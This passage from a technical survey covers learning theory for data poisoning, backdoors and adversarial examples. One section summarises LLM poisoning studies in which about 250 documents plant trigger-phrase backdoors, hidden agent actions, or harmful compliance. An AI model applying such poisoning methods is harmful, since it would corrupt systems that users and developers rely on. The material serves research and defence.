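The matching learner splits the sample into about 7ηn parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. In the example with v = 10, that makes 700 voters with about 143 training examples each. The adversary's 100 changes can spoil at most 100 voters, so it can cause an error only on inputs where at least 250 voters were already wrong. A good learner with 143 clean examples has an expected error of at most about 7%, so at most a fifth of test inputs can have 250 or more wrong voters. The general theorem uses a looser count and gives a bound of 42vη.

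The vote also shows how stable each prediction is. If 500 of the 700 voters agree, changing fewer than 150 training examples can't reverse the result. This certifies that the clean data would have led to the same prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

As with test-time robustness, the best known learner here outputs a vote that may not belong to H. For linear rules, Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that outputs a single linear rule, but its guarantee is of order v³η. They leave open whether this guarantee can be improved.

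### The poisoned coin

When no rule is perfect, the lower-bound argument starts from a problem with one input, whose label is a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p. The learner sees n tosses, up to ηn of which the adversary may have changed, and must predict one more toss that the adversary has already seen. A learner who knew p would be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after an unaltered sample with bias p. At p = 1/2 + √η, predicting 0 has an error rate 2√η higher than predicting 1, so a learner that does well without an attack must have F(p) close to 1. Similarly, F(p) must be close to 0 at p = 1/2 − √η. For η = 0.1%, these two biases are 53.2% and 46.8%.

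The range between them divides into about 32 steps of width 2η, or 0.2 percentage points. F climbs from near 0 to near 1 over this range, so it must rise by about 3 percentage points in at least one step. The adversary chooses the bias p* in the middle of that step. If the coming toss is 1, it changes some of the 1s in the sample to 0s, so that the data look like tosses with bias p* − η. If the coming toss is 0, it makes them look like tosses with bias p* + η. Either way, the learner becomes less likely to predict correctly. The excess error is at least half the rise in F, or about 1.6 percentage points. A learner could let F climb more slowly over a wider range of biases, but it would then make more errors on clean data, and the best compromise leaves an excess error of order √η.

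For a class of VC dimension v, the adversary uses v coins, all equally likely to be the test input. Each coin accounts for about n/v tosses, and the adversary makes all its changes to the tosses of the test coin. It can therefore change a fraction vη of that coin's tosses, or 1% when v = 10 and η = 0.1%, so √η becomes √(vη).

To stop a learner from working out one coin's bias from the others, Chornomaz and colleagues draw each bias independently from a fixed list of hard values that doesn't depend on n. For any learner, at least one distribution therefore keeps the excess at order √(vη) for infinitely many sample sizes, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

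### Why deterministic learners fail

A deterministic learner always makes the same prediction from the same sample. One example is the rule that predicts whichever side of a coin came up more often. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of 1s is within 1,000 of half a million about 95% of the time. An adversary with η = 0.1% can change 1,000 tosses, enough to reverse any such majority. The attack raises the rule's error rate from 50%, the rate for any rule on a fair coin, to about 98%.

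Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic rule has this weakness. A rule that predicts 0 after seeing only 1s, or 1 after seeing only 0s, clearly fails. For any other rule, the probability of predicting 1 changes continuously from 0 to 1 as the bias p goes from 0 to 1, so it is exactly one half at some p. An inequality due to Michel Talagrand shows that, at this p, changing a small fraction of the tosses is enough to reverse the prediction for nearly every sample. With ten million tosses, 10,000 changes are enough for all but about 0.01% of samples.

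Deterministic learners are still useful when the best rule in H is nearly perfect. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's clean error, plus a term of order vη. The constant can't be below 2, so when the best rule is wrong almost half the time, the bound allows an error close to 100%.

### How random choice helps

For a single coin, predicting the majority of about 1/η randomly chosen tosses is enough. With η = 0.1%, that means 1,000 tosses, and the adversary has changed one of them on average. One change matters only if the vote is almost tied, which happens about 2.5% of the time with a fair coin.

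For larger classes, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random, with a strong preference for rules that fit the data. In a finite class of m rules, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to

exp(−t · err(h)), where t = √(ln m / η)

and err(h) is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. The adversary can change each err(h) by at most η, so no rule's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2tη). A larger t would follow the data more closely but give the adversary more influence, and this choice balances the two.

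In the coin problem, the two rules are "always predict 1" and "always predict 0". At η = 0.1%, t is about 26. If the rules fit the sample equally well, changing 0.1% of the tosses moves the probabilities of choosing them from 50% each to 51.3% and 48.7%. The same change would flip the majority rule's prediction. Choosing at random can make the average training error up to 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the better rule.

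If H is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite class. It draws a small random subsample from one half of the data, about 50 examples for v = 10 and η = 0.1%, and keeps one rule for each way that H can label those inputs. The adversary doesn't know which examples the learner will draw, so the chance that it has altered any of them is at most 10%. The learner then applies the exponential weights to the rules it kept, using examples from the other half of the data.

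### When the adversary sees the random bits

Random subsampling seems to depend on keeping the sample secret. If an adversary allowed 1,000 changes knew which 1,000 of a million tosses the learner would use, it could change all of them. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the need for secrecy by using its randomness differently.

The learner first computes the probability q with which its original method would predict 1 on x, averaged over all its random choices. It then draws a single random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most q. Its predictions have the same probabilities as before, but knowing r no longer helps the adversary. Suppose the true label is 1, q is 0.60 on the clean sample, and no allowed change to the data can push q below 0.57. The best attack is to lower q to 0.57 whatever r is. It succeeds with probability 43%, when r is above 0.57,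 and an adversary who couldn't see r would do equally well.

Hanneke and colleagues' attack on deterministic learners does not work here, even though the learner is deterministic once r is fixed. The attack needs a coin whose bias suits the learner's particular rule, but that rule depends on r, and the adversary must choose the distribution before r is fixed. The guarantee would fail if the adversary could choose the distribution afterwards.

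### When a class has room for a backdoor

Targeted poisoning changes only the training data. A backdoor attack also adds a trigger to the test input, so the attacker can use one altered training set against every input that carries the trigger.

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), ask when a class of rules has room for such an attack. Their answer is the memorization capacity, which counts how many extra sets of inputs a rule can memorise, with any labels, while still matching the true rule on clean data. These sets have to be irrelevant, meaning that clean data practically never fall in them. Manoj and Blum prove two results, both for sets that a permitted trigger can produce:

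- If the capacity is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists.
- If the capacity is 0, no backdoor attack can succeed under their definition.

The first result gives a sufficient condition for the attacker, and the second is an impossibility result. Manoj and Blum also show that the adversary can run k attacks at once, each with its own trigger, if the capacity is at least k. Manoj (2025) restates these results in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*.

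A linear image classifier can be backdoored if one corner pixel is black in every clean image. The weight on that pixel has no effect on clean images, so it can be made large enough that lighting up the pixel decides the label. If ten inputs all occur in clean data, a class that can label them in every way has VC dimension 10 but capacity 0, because changing any label would cause an error on clean data. That class is still open to targeted poisoning, which works on inputs that are rare in clean data rather than absent from it, as a backdoor requires.

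This difference affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Suppose a learner fits all its training examples, and H contains a rule that is right on clean data and gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. By the usual sample-size bounds, on the order of v/γ poisoned examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to make the learned rule give the attacker's label to all but a fraction γ of triggered inputs. This number doesn't depend on how many clean examples there are, because none of them contains the trigger.

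### Counting poisoned documents in language models

Large language models learn from public web text, which attackers can edit. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

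They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

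The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's effect changed little between these models, although the corruption rate fell by a factor of more than 20.

The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger meant to switch its output from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, how well the trigger worked depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned two chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For one of them, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

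These results are consistent with the rates for targeted poisoning, which measure error on inputs from the clean distribution, where the trigger practically never occurs. If the adversary changes 250 examples and n keeps growing, η tends to zero, and so do vη and √(vη), but this doesn't limit the error on inputs that contain the trigger. The near-constant count fits the capacity argument better, although nobody has shown that language models meet its formal conditions.

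The study tested only simple behaviours, and its largest model was small compared with leading systems. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. In limited tests, backdoors from pretraining also didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that a gibberish backdoor doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

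Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but suggest that harder behaviours need more of them. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden action in an agent, a model that can use software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and some runs with 750 failed even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. Clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, but they helped to hide it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

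*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a more complex backdoor survives the whole training process. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after the final training stage. With 0.01% or 0.0005% poisoned, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Even 0.0005% is three times the share of poisoned data that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

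### Some test inputs are much harder to attack

Averages can also hide large differences between test inputs. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues attacked image classifiers by altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The alterations were too small for a person to notice, and every altered image kept its correct label. Each attack was meant to make the trained network give one particular test image a chosen wrong label.

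For 100 images of planes and all nine wrong labels, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. In 59% of the cases it worked in all eight trials, while in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found that they could often predict the difference without running an attack. They trained networks on clean data many times and recorded how consistently each test image got the right label during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently classified planes and 94% of the time on the least consistently classified ones. Some of this gap may be trivial, since the clean network already predicted the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label they examined. But a gap also appeared in a second experiment, which used only images that clean networks classified correctly by the end of training.

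The difference between the most and least consistent images was clearer with smaller budgets. For images of dogs, attacks on 1% of the training data almost always succeeded against both groups. At 0.1%, they succeeded 26% of the time against the most consistent images and 66% against the least consistent. The predictor failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test on that dataset, the least consistent images were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues think the networks had learned too little from so few images per class for the training record to be informative.

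## Concentration of measure as a common source of both limits

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny, a property called concentration of measure. With 10,000 fair coin tosses, for example, 98% of outcomes have between 4,884 and 5,116 heads. Turning over 232 coins (2.3%) is therefore enough to move 99% of all outcomes into the 1% with the fewest heads. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this fact to derive both a test-time attack, where the point that moves is an input, and a training-time attack, where it is a whole training set.

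### A proof for independent coordinates

Let x be a random point with n independent coordinates, which may be features or training examples. For any set S with probability μ, let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S, which is the smallest number of coordinates that must change to move x into S.

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. If changing one coordinate never changes f by more than 1, then f falls b or more below its mean with probability at most e^(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for b or more above the mean. The argument has three steps:

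1. Changing one coordinate changes the distance to S by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Write a for the mean distance.
2. Every point in S has f = 0, which is a below the mean. Therefore μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), which gives a ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).
3. At most a fraction e^(−2b²/n) of points have a distance of a + b or more. This fraction equals γ when b = √(n ln(1/γ)/2).

All but a fraction γ of points therefore lie within

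√(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/γ)/2)

changes of S. With n = 10,000 and μ = γ = 1%, each term is about 152 and the sum is about 304. The set S can have any shape, however scattered. The coin example, where 232 changes are needed, shows that the general bound can't be much lower.

Because the bound grows as √n, the share of coordinates that must change shrinks as n grows. When μ = γ = 1%, the share is 30% for 100 coordinates, 3% for 10,000 and 0.3% for a million.

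### The two attacks

For the test-time attack, S is the error region, the set of inputs the model gets wrong. If the 10,000 features of an input are independent and the model misclassifies 1% of inputs, an adversary can make it misclassify 99% of inputs by changing about 304 features. This is an impossibility result for the learner because it holds for every classifier with that error rate and for any number of classes.

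For the training-time attack, each coordinate is one labelled example. S is the set of training sets from which a deterministic learner produces some bad outcome, such as an error on a particular test input or a model whose risk exceeds a threshold. If 1% of clean training sets with 10,000 examples lead to that outcome, an adversary can produce it from 99% of them by replacing about 304 examples. The altered training set could have arisen by chance, so all its labels are correct, and a defence that only looks for wrong labels can't stop the attack.

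| | Test-time attack | Training-time attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point that moves | an input | a training set |
| One coordinate | a feature | a labelled example |
| Set S | inputs the model gets wrong | samples that lead to the bad outcome |
| Why the coordinates are independent | by assumption about the inputs | because the examples are independent draws |
| Changes needed at n = 10,000, from 1% to 99% | about 304 | about 304 |

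An adversary whose number of changes may vary between samples can produce the bad outcome every time, with 152 changes on average. Earlier attacks with correctly labelled examples were far weaker. They raised the probability of an error by only about the fraction of the training data they altered, so altering 3% added about three percentage points.

The training-time theorem also covers randomized learners, as long as the training set alone determines whether the bad outcome occurs. One such outcome is that the learner has at least a 10% chance of erring on a particular input. An adversary who forces this outcome guarantees only that chance of an error, not an actual error.

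Concentration also occurs beyond the case of independent coordinates under Hamming distance. Mahloujifar and colleagues' examples include the sphere and the unit cube under Euclidean distance, and random permutations under Hamming distance. For independent Gaussian features with variance 1, at least 99% of inputs lie within a Euclidean distance of 4.65 of any region with probability 1%. This distance doesn't depend on the number of features, but the typical length of an input grows as features are added, reaching 100 at 10,000 features.

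### Finding the changes efficiently

The proof shows that a nearby point in S exists but gives no practical way to find it. If finding one took exponentially long, a real adversary might never succeed. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) rules out this defence when the starting probability of the bad outcome is roughly constant. Its polynomial-time algorithms find both training-time and test-time attacks that make on the order of √n changes. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends the result to any starting probability that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n.

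The later algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one it estimates p, the probability that the point will end up in S if chance decides all the remaining coordinates. It replaces the current value with the best available one if

- doing so would raise p by a factor of at least e^λ, or
- keeping the current value would lower p by a factor of at least e^λ.

Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone.

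Suppose the algorithm has the exact value of every p. The logarithm of p starts at ln μ and has to reach zero. Each replacement raises it by at least λ, and chance movements at the other coordinates lower it by at most λ²/2 each on average. The expected number of replacements is then at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. Choosing λ to minimize this bound gives √(2n ln(1/μ)). For n = 10,000 and μ = 1%, λ is about 0.03 and the algorithm makes at most 304 replacements on average, twice the 152 from the existence proof.

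The earlier algorithm looked for additive changes in p of about 1/√n. If p starts below that size, it can fall to zero by chance before the algorithm acts. Measuring changes as ratios avoids this, but requires accurate estimates of p even when p is small. The full algorithm stops in the rare cases where p becomes too small to estimate.

To attack a learner this way, the adversary needs to draw correctly labelled examples and run the learner many times, but doesn't need to know how the learner works. It can choose each replacement before seeing the later examples, so the attack works on data that arrive one at a time. Simply trying random points near the original would almost never find one in S, and Etesami and colleagues prove that any method that fixes all its queries in advance can need exponentially many. An efficient algorithm must also test points far from the original, although the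 goal is to find a close one.

### Why some learners tolerate a constant fraction of corruption

These attacks need to change only a vanishing fraction of the examples as n grows. This is compatible with the guarantee that the most consistent rule keeps its clean error at order η under untargeted corruption, because the number of examples an attacker must change depends on how likely the bad outcome was before the attack.

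Suppose a class contains two rules that disagree on 30% of inputs, and the learner picks the one with fewer training errors. With 10,000 clean examples, the wrong rule can tie with the true one only if no example falls in the disputed region. The probability of this is μ = 0.7^10,000, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴⁹, so the first term of the bound alone is about 4,223 changes. The adversary actually needs fewer, but still a constant fraction of the data. An adversary restricted to correct labels must replace all of the roughly 3,000 disputed examples, and one who may use false labels must change about 1,500.

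If the bad outcome has probability e^(−cn), the first term is n√(c/2), which is a constant fraction of the sample. The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that, for at least half of all clean samples of 10,000 examples, replacing up to 1,000 of them never leads to the bad outcome. Without an attack, the outcome then has probability below 10⁻⁷⁶. A learner can therefore tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of its sample only if failures on clean data are exponentially rare.

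A high overall error can be that rare, but an error on one particular input usually isn't. If a learner gets an input wrong for 0.1% of clean training sets of 10,000 examples, an attacker can produce that error from 99% of training sets with about 338 substitutions. Each altered model may still have a low overall error. Etesami and colleagues use this distinction to explain why their attacks don't contradict robust learning. They note that the defences bound a model's overall risk or estimate a distribution's parameters, while the attacks raise the probability of a chosen yes-or-no outcome.

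Some learners also limit targeted attacks. The voting learner of Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues keeps the share of vulnerable test inputs to order vη. This is possible because the probability of error before the attack differs between inputs. An average error of 0.1% could mean that the learner misclassifies every input for 0.1% of training sets, or that it misclassifies 0.2% of inputs for half of training sets and the rest almost never. In the second case, the theorem gives an attack that changes few training examples only for that 0.2% of inputs.

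### What the definition of error changes

The test-time attack uses the error-region definition, so the theorem gives no attack on a perfect classifier. Changing 304 features may also be easy to notice, because each feature can change by any amount.

Under the prediction-change definition, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if a model gives a label to a non-negligible share of inputs, an adversary can make it give that label to almost every other input. If the model predicts two labels equally often and inputs have 10,000 independent features, changing about 222 features can switch the prediction on 99% of inputs.

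The same reasoning gives a lower bound on robust risk measured against the original label, without assuming any starting error. With ten equally common classes, a deterministic classifier must give some label to at least 10% of inputs. About 259 changes can move 99% of inputs to points the classifier gives that label, and 90% of inputs have a different true label, so the adversary can cause an error on at least 89%. With two equally common classes, 211 changes are enough to make this risk at least 49%. These bounds follow from the distribution of the inputs alone, so no training method can avoid them.

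### When the distribution does not concentrate

The independence assumption is standard for training data but clearly false for the features of an image, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In an extreme case, a single coin toss decides whether all 10,000 pixels are black or all are white, and turning one image into the other requires changing every pixel.

Some theorems replace independence with a limit on how tightly a class may cluster. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, restate one by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in a cube with sides of length 1. If a classifier assigns a class less than half the cube's volume, the probability that an input from that class is misclassified or lies within a Euclidean distance ε of a different prediction is at least

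1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U = 1 and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.3%. If it instead fills a smaller cube with sides of length 1/2, U is 2^n. With 10,000 features, the bound is then negative for any ε below about 47, which is almost the full diagonal of the smaller cube.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that robustness requires some clustering of this kind. For example, inputs might have 3,072 features and lie in a ball of radius 1, with an adversary that can move them a Euclidean distance of up to ε = 0.1. An input then withstands every attack only if it lies at least 0.1 inside the region where the classifier assigns the correct label. Shrinking a region by that distance leaves at most e^(−307) of its volume, or about 10⁻¹³³. So a classifier can have robust risk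 δ only if at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region that small.

Small volume alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because several classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues show that one exists if, in addition, all but a small share of each class's probability lies on a set more than 2ε from the other classes' sets. The classifier assigns each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set. In one of their examples on a sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with distances from that point uniformly distributed, and the second covers the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates them, and an adversary with ε = 0.01 can push only 10% of the first class across it.

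Pal and colleagues call this clustering "concentration", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes robustness harder to achieve. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) calls it "localization" and extends the necessary condition to adversaries who change a limited number of features. A distribution can be localized and also show concentration of measure. For example, shrinking a uniform cube makes it more localized but leaves it just as concentrated relative to its size. Whether an attack is possible then depends on how ε compares with the size of each class and the distance between classes.

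### Measuring concentration in image datasets

Researchers test whether concentration explains the vulnerability of image classifiers by looking for a region that contains a given share of images but gains few more when expanded by ε. If such a region exists, a classifier that is wrong only there would be fairly robust, so concentration can't force a high error under attack.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed the first general method. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched instead for half-spaces, which grow the least for some Gaussian distributions. Their regions expanded far less:

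| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues: share before and after expansion | Prescott and colleagues: share before and after expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Prescott and colleagues tested their half-space method on artificial Gaussian data with 784 features, where the right answer is known. A region of probability 5% must expand to at least 25.95% at ε = 1. Their method found a region that expanded to 26.37%, while the best region found by the older method expanded to 89.75%.

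Both groups chose their regions on one part of the data and measured them on another, so their results avoid the downward bias of L* on a finite dataset. The half-space result shows that a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 5% clean error could have only 6.3% error under attack at 8/255, compared with 24.7% for the best model on RobustBench. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues concluded that concentration isn't the only cause of vulnerability. Prescott and colleagues went further and ruled it out as an important cause on these image benchmarks.

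These hypothetical classifiers may be impossible to learn, because constructing one requires knowing the true label of every image and then deliberately mislabeling a chosen region. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the search for the region that expands least ignores labels. With two Gaussian classes, that region is a half-space far from the boundary between them, where the correct label is obvious and a sensible classifier makes few mistakes. Real errors tend to occur near the boundary, where an adversary can exploit them more easily.

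Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to regions with ambiguous images. They used a set of human judgements for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and gave each image an uncertainty score:

1 − (share of people choosing the assigned label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the assigned label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. It averaged below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models misclassified. For a model with a clean error of at least 8%, restricting the search to sets with an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from 90% to 82%, compared with the 66% reached by the best model at the time.

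The method Zhang and Evans use can't establish 82% as a ceiling on robust accuracy, though they describe it as the most one can hope for. It searches greedily and only over unions of simple shapes, so it may miss an equally ambiguous region that expands less. The best robust accuracy has since risen to about 75%, much closer to their estimate.

Benchmarks like MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only small images, and concentration might matter more at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the content. As resolution increased, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what most concentration theorems assume. Yet attacks needed less distortion to reach a fixed success rate, both on standard networks and on ones designed to be robust.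 Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

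## Random noise compared with adversarial perturbation of test inputs

Random noise in test inputs, such as grain from a camera sensor, does much less damage than an attack of the same size. In the example with one feature and class means at +1 and −1, an adversary who moves every input 0.5 towards the threshold raises the error from 15.9% to 30.9%. If a fair coin picks the direction of each shift instead, the error is 30.9% for inputs that move towards the threshold and 6.7% for those that move away, so the average is 18.8%. Random label noise and random noise in regression features differ from this noise because they act on the training data.

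With one feature, a random shift points in the harmful direction half the time. Adding 3,071 irrelevant features gives each input as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. If the shift's length stays at 0.5, the adversary puts all of it into the one useful feature and still causes an error of 30.9%. A shift in a random direction typically changes that feature by about 0.009, which raises the error by a thousandth of a percentage point.

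### Why the gap grows with the square root of the dimension

If an input lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary, an adversary can cross the boundary by moving the input a distance r straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along that shortest path, so a random step of length L covers about L/√d of the distance. A random step must therefore have a length of order r√d to cross. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is 388.

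With 3,072 features, a random step of length 55r crosses the boundary about 16% of the time, but a step of length 10r crosses it only about once in 70 million tries.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d gap for linear classifiers. In their running example, each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the images with a vertical line, and darker by a in the others. A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line, but it can label every image correctly by adding up the brightness. For images of 100 by 100 pixels and a = 0.001, an adversary can defeat this classifier by changing each pixel by 0.001, while random noise has to change each pixel by about 0.1.

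### Curved boundaries, many classes and partly random noise

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to curved boundaries and K classes. They also introduced semi-random noise, which lies between random noise and an adversarial attack. The adversary picks the most harmful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. At m = 1 the adversary chooses only the perturbation's length and sign, and at m = d the adversary is unrestricted. If the shortest path to the boundary has length r, its projection onto the random subspace has length about r√(m/d), so the adversary needs a perturbation of length about r√(d/m).

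For curved boundaries, the theorem needs a limit on the curvature κ. To find κ, take the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. At the most sharply bent point this ball is smallest, and κ is 1 divided by its radius. A flat boundary has κ = 0. Write r_k for the distance from the input to the boundary with class k. The condition is

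κ·r_k ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)·(m/d)

for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The shortest perturbation in the subspace that changes the prediction then has a length between

0.875·√ζ₁·r√(d/m) and 1.45·√ζ₂·r√(d/m)

with probability at least 1 − 4(K + 2)δ. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m and δ, and both approach 1 as m grows. The lower limit is an impossibility result for the attacker, and the upper limit gives a length that is sufficient for an attack.

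The number of classes makes little difference because it affects only the probability. For photographs with 150,528 features and a subspace with 1% as many dimensions, √(d/m) is 10. With 95% probability, the length is between 8.2r and 15.6r for ten classes, and between 8.0r and 15.9r for a thousand. The curvature condition is stricter. With a thousand classes, the touching balls must have a radius of at least 600 times r_k.

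At m = 1, purely random noise, the theorem is nearly useless for curved boundaries. For CIFAR-10 and 95% probability, the upper limit is about 2,300 times r√d, and the balls need a radius of nearly 40 billion times r_k. The evidence for r√(d/m) on real networks therefore comes from measurement. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers, all from 2016 or earlier, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a set of photographs in a thousand classes). For subspaces down to d/100 dimensions, the average ratio of the measured length to r√(d/m) was between 1.00 and 1.10. They didn't estimate the curvature, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries looked almost flat except where several classes met.

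The semi-random result is bad for the defender because an adversary limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted one, and that may still be invisible in a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely out of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the network's label for a photograph, and a person couldn't see it.

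### What errors under noise imply about nearby errors

The same geometry works in the other direction. If a model makes mistakes on noisy copies of an image, there is probably a mistake much closer to the image itself. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Suppose the model gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong and its error region is a half-space. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then exactly

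−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a classifier with a linear decision boundary misclassifies μ = 1% of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error is at a Euclidean distance of 2.33σ from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while a noisy copy is typically 5.54 from the original.

For an error region of any shape, a theorem bounds the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies, rather than from the original. If 1% of the copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Half-spaces keep the copies as far from errors as possible, for the same reason that they were optimal in Dobriban and colleagues' Gaussian problem. The original can be much farther from an error than its copies are. Suppose a model errs on exactly the points more than 5.71 from a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, it gets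 1% of noisy copies wrong, and a typical copy is only about 0.16 from an error, but the original is 5.71 from one.

This theorem is an impossibility result. At σ = 0.1, the typical noisy copy can be at least 0.5 from the nearest error only if the model misclassifies at most 3 in 10 million noisy copies.

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviation was for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted. When the formula is applied to a single wrong label, it can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. For a photograph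 of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found an error with a different label at 0.024.

Measuring a classifier's errors on images with random noise is an easy way to check a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues did this for several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none of those defences had reduced the errors. The test can also reject a defence that works, since Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network became more robust to small adversarial perturbations without improving on noisy images.

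### How often random tests miss a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how likely a random search is to reveal that an input can be attacked. If a flat boundary lies at distance r and the perturbation is uniform in a ball of radius L, where L is at least r, the probability of crossing is at most

½(1 − r²/L²)^(d/2).

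With 3,072 features and L = 5r, this is below 10⁻²⁷.

They then trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, a simple gradient attack worked on 90% of the correctly classified test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the attack's perturbation. At twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for 0.2% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, which have about 50 times as many input features, the figures at ten times the length were 2.5% and 1.4%.

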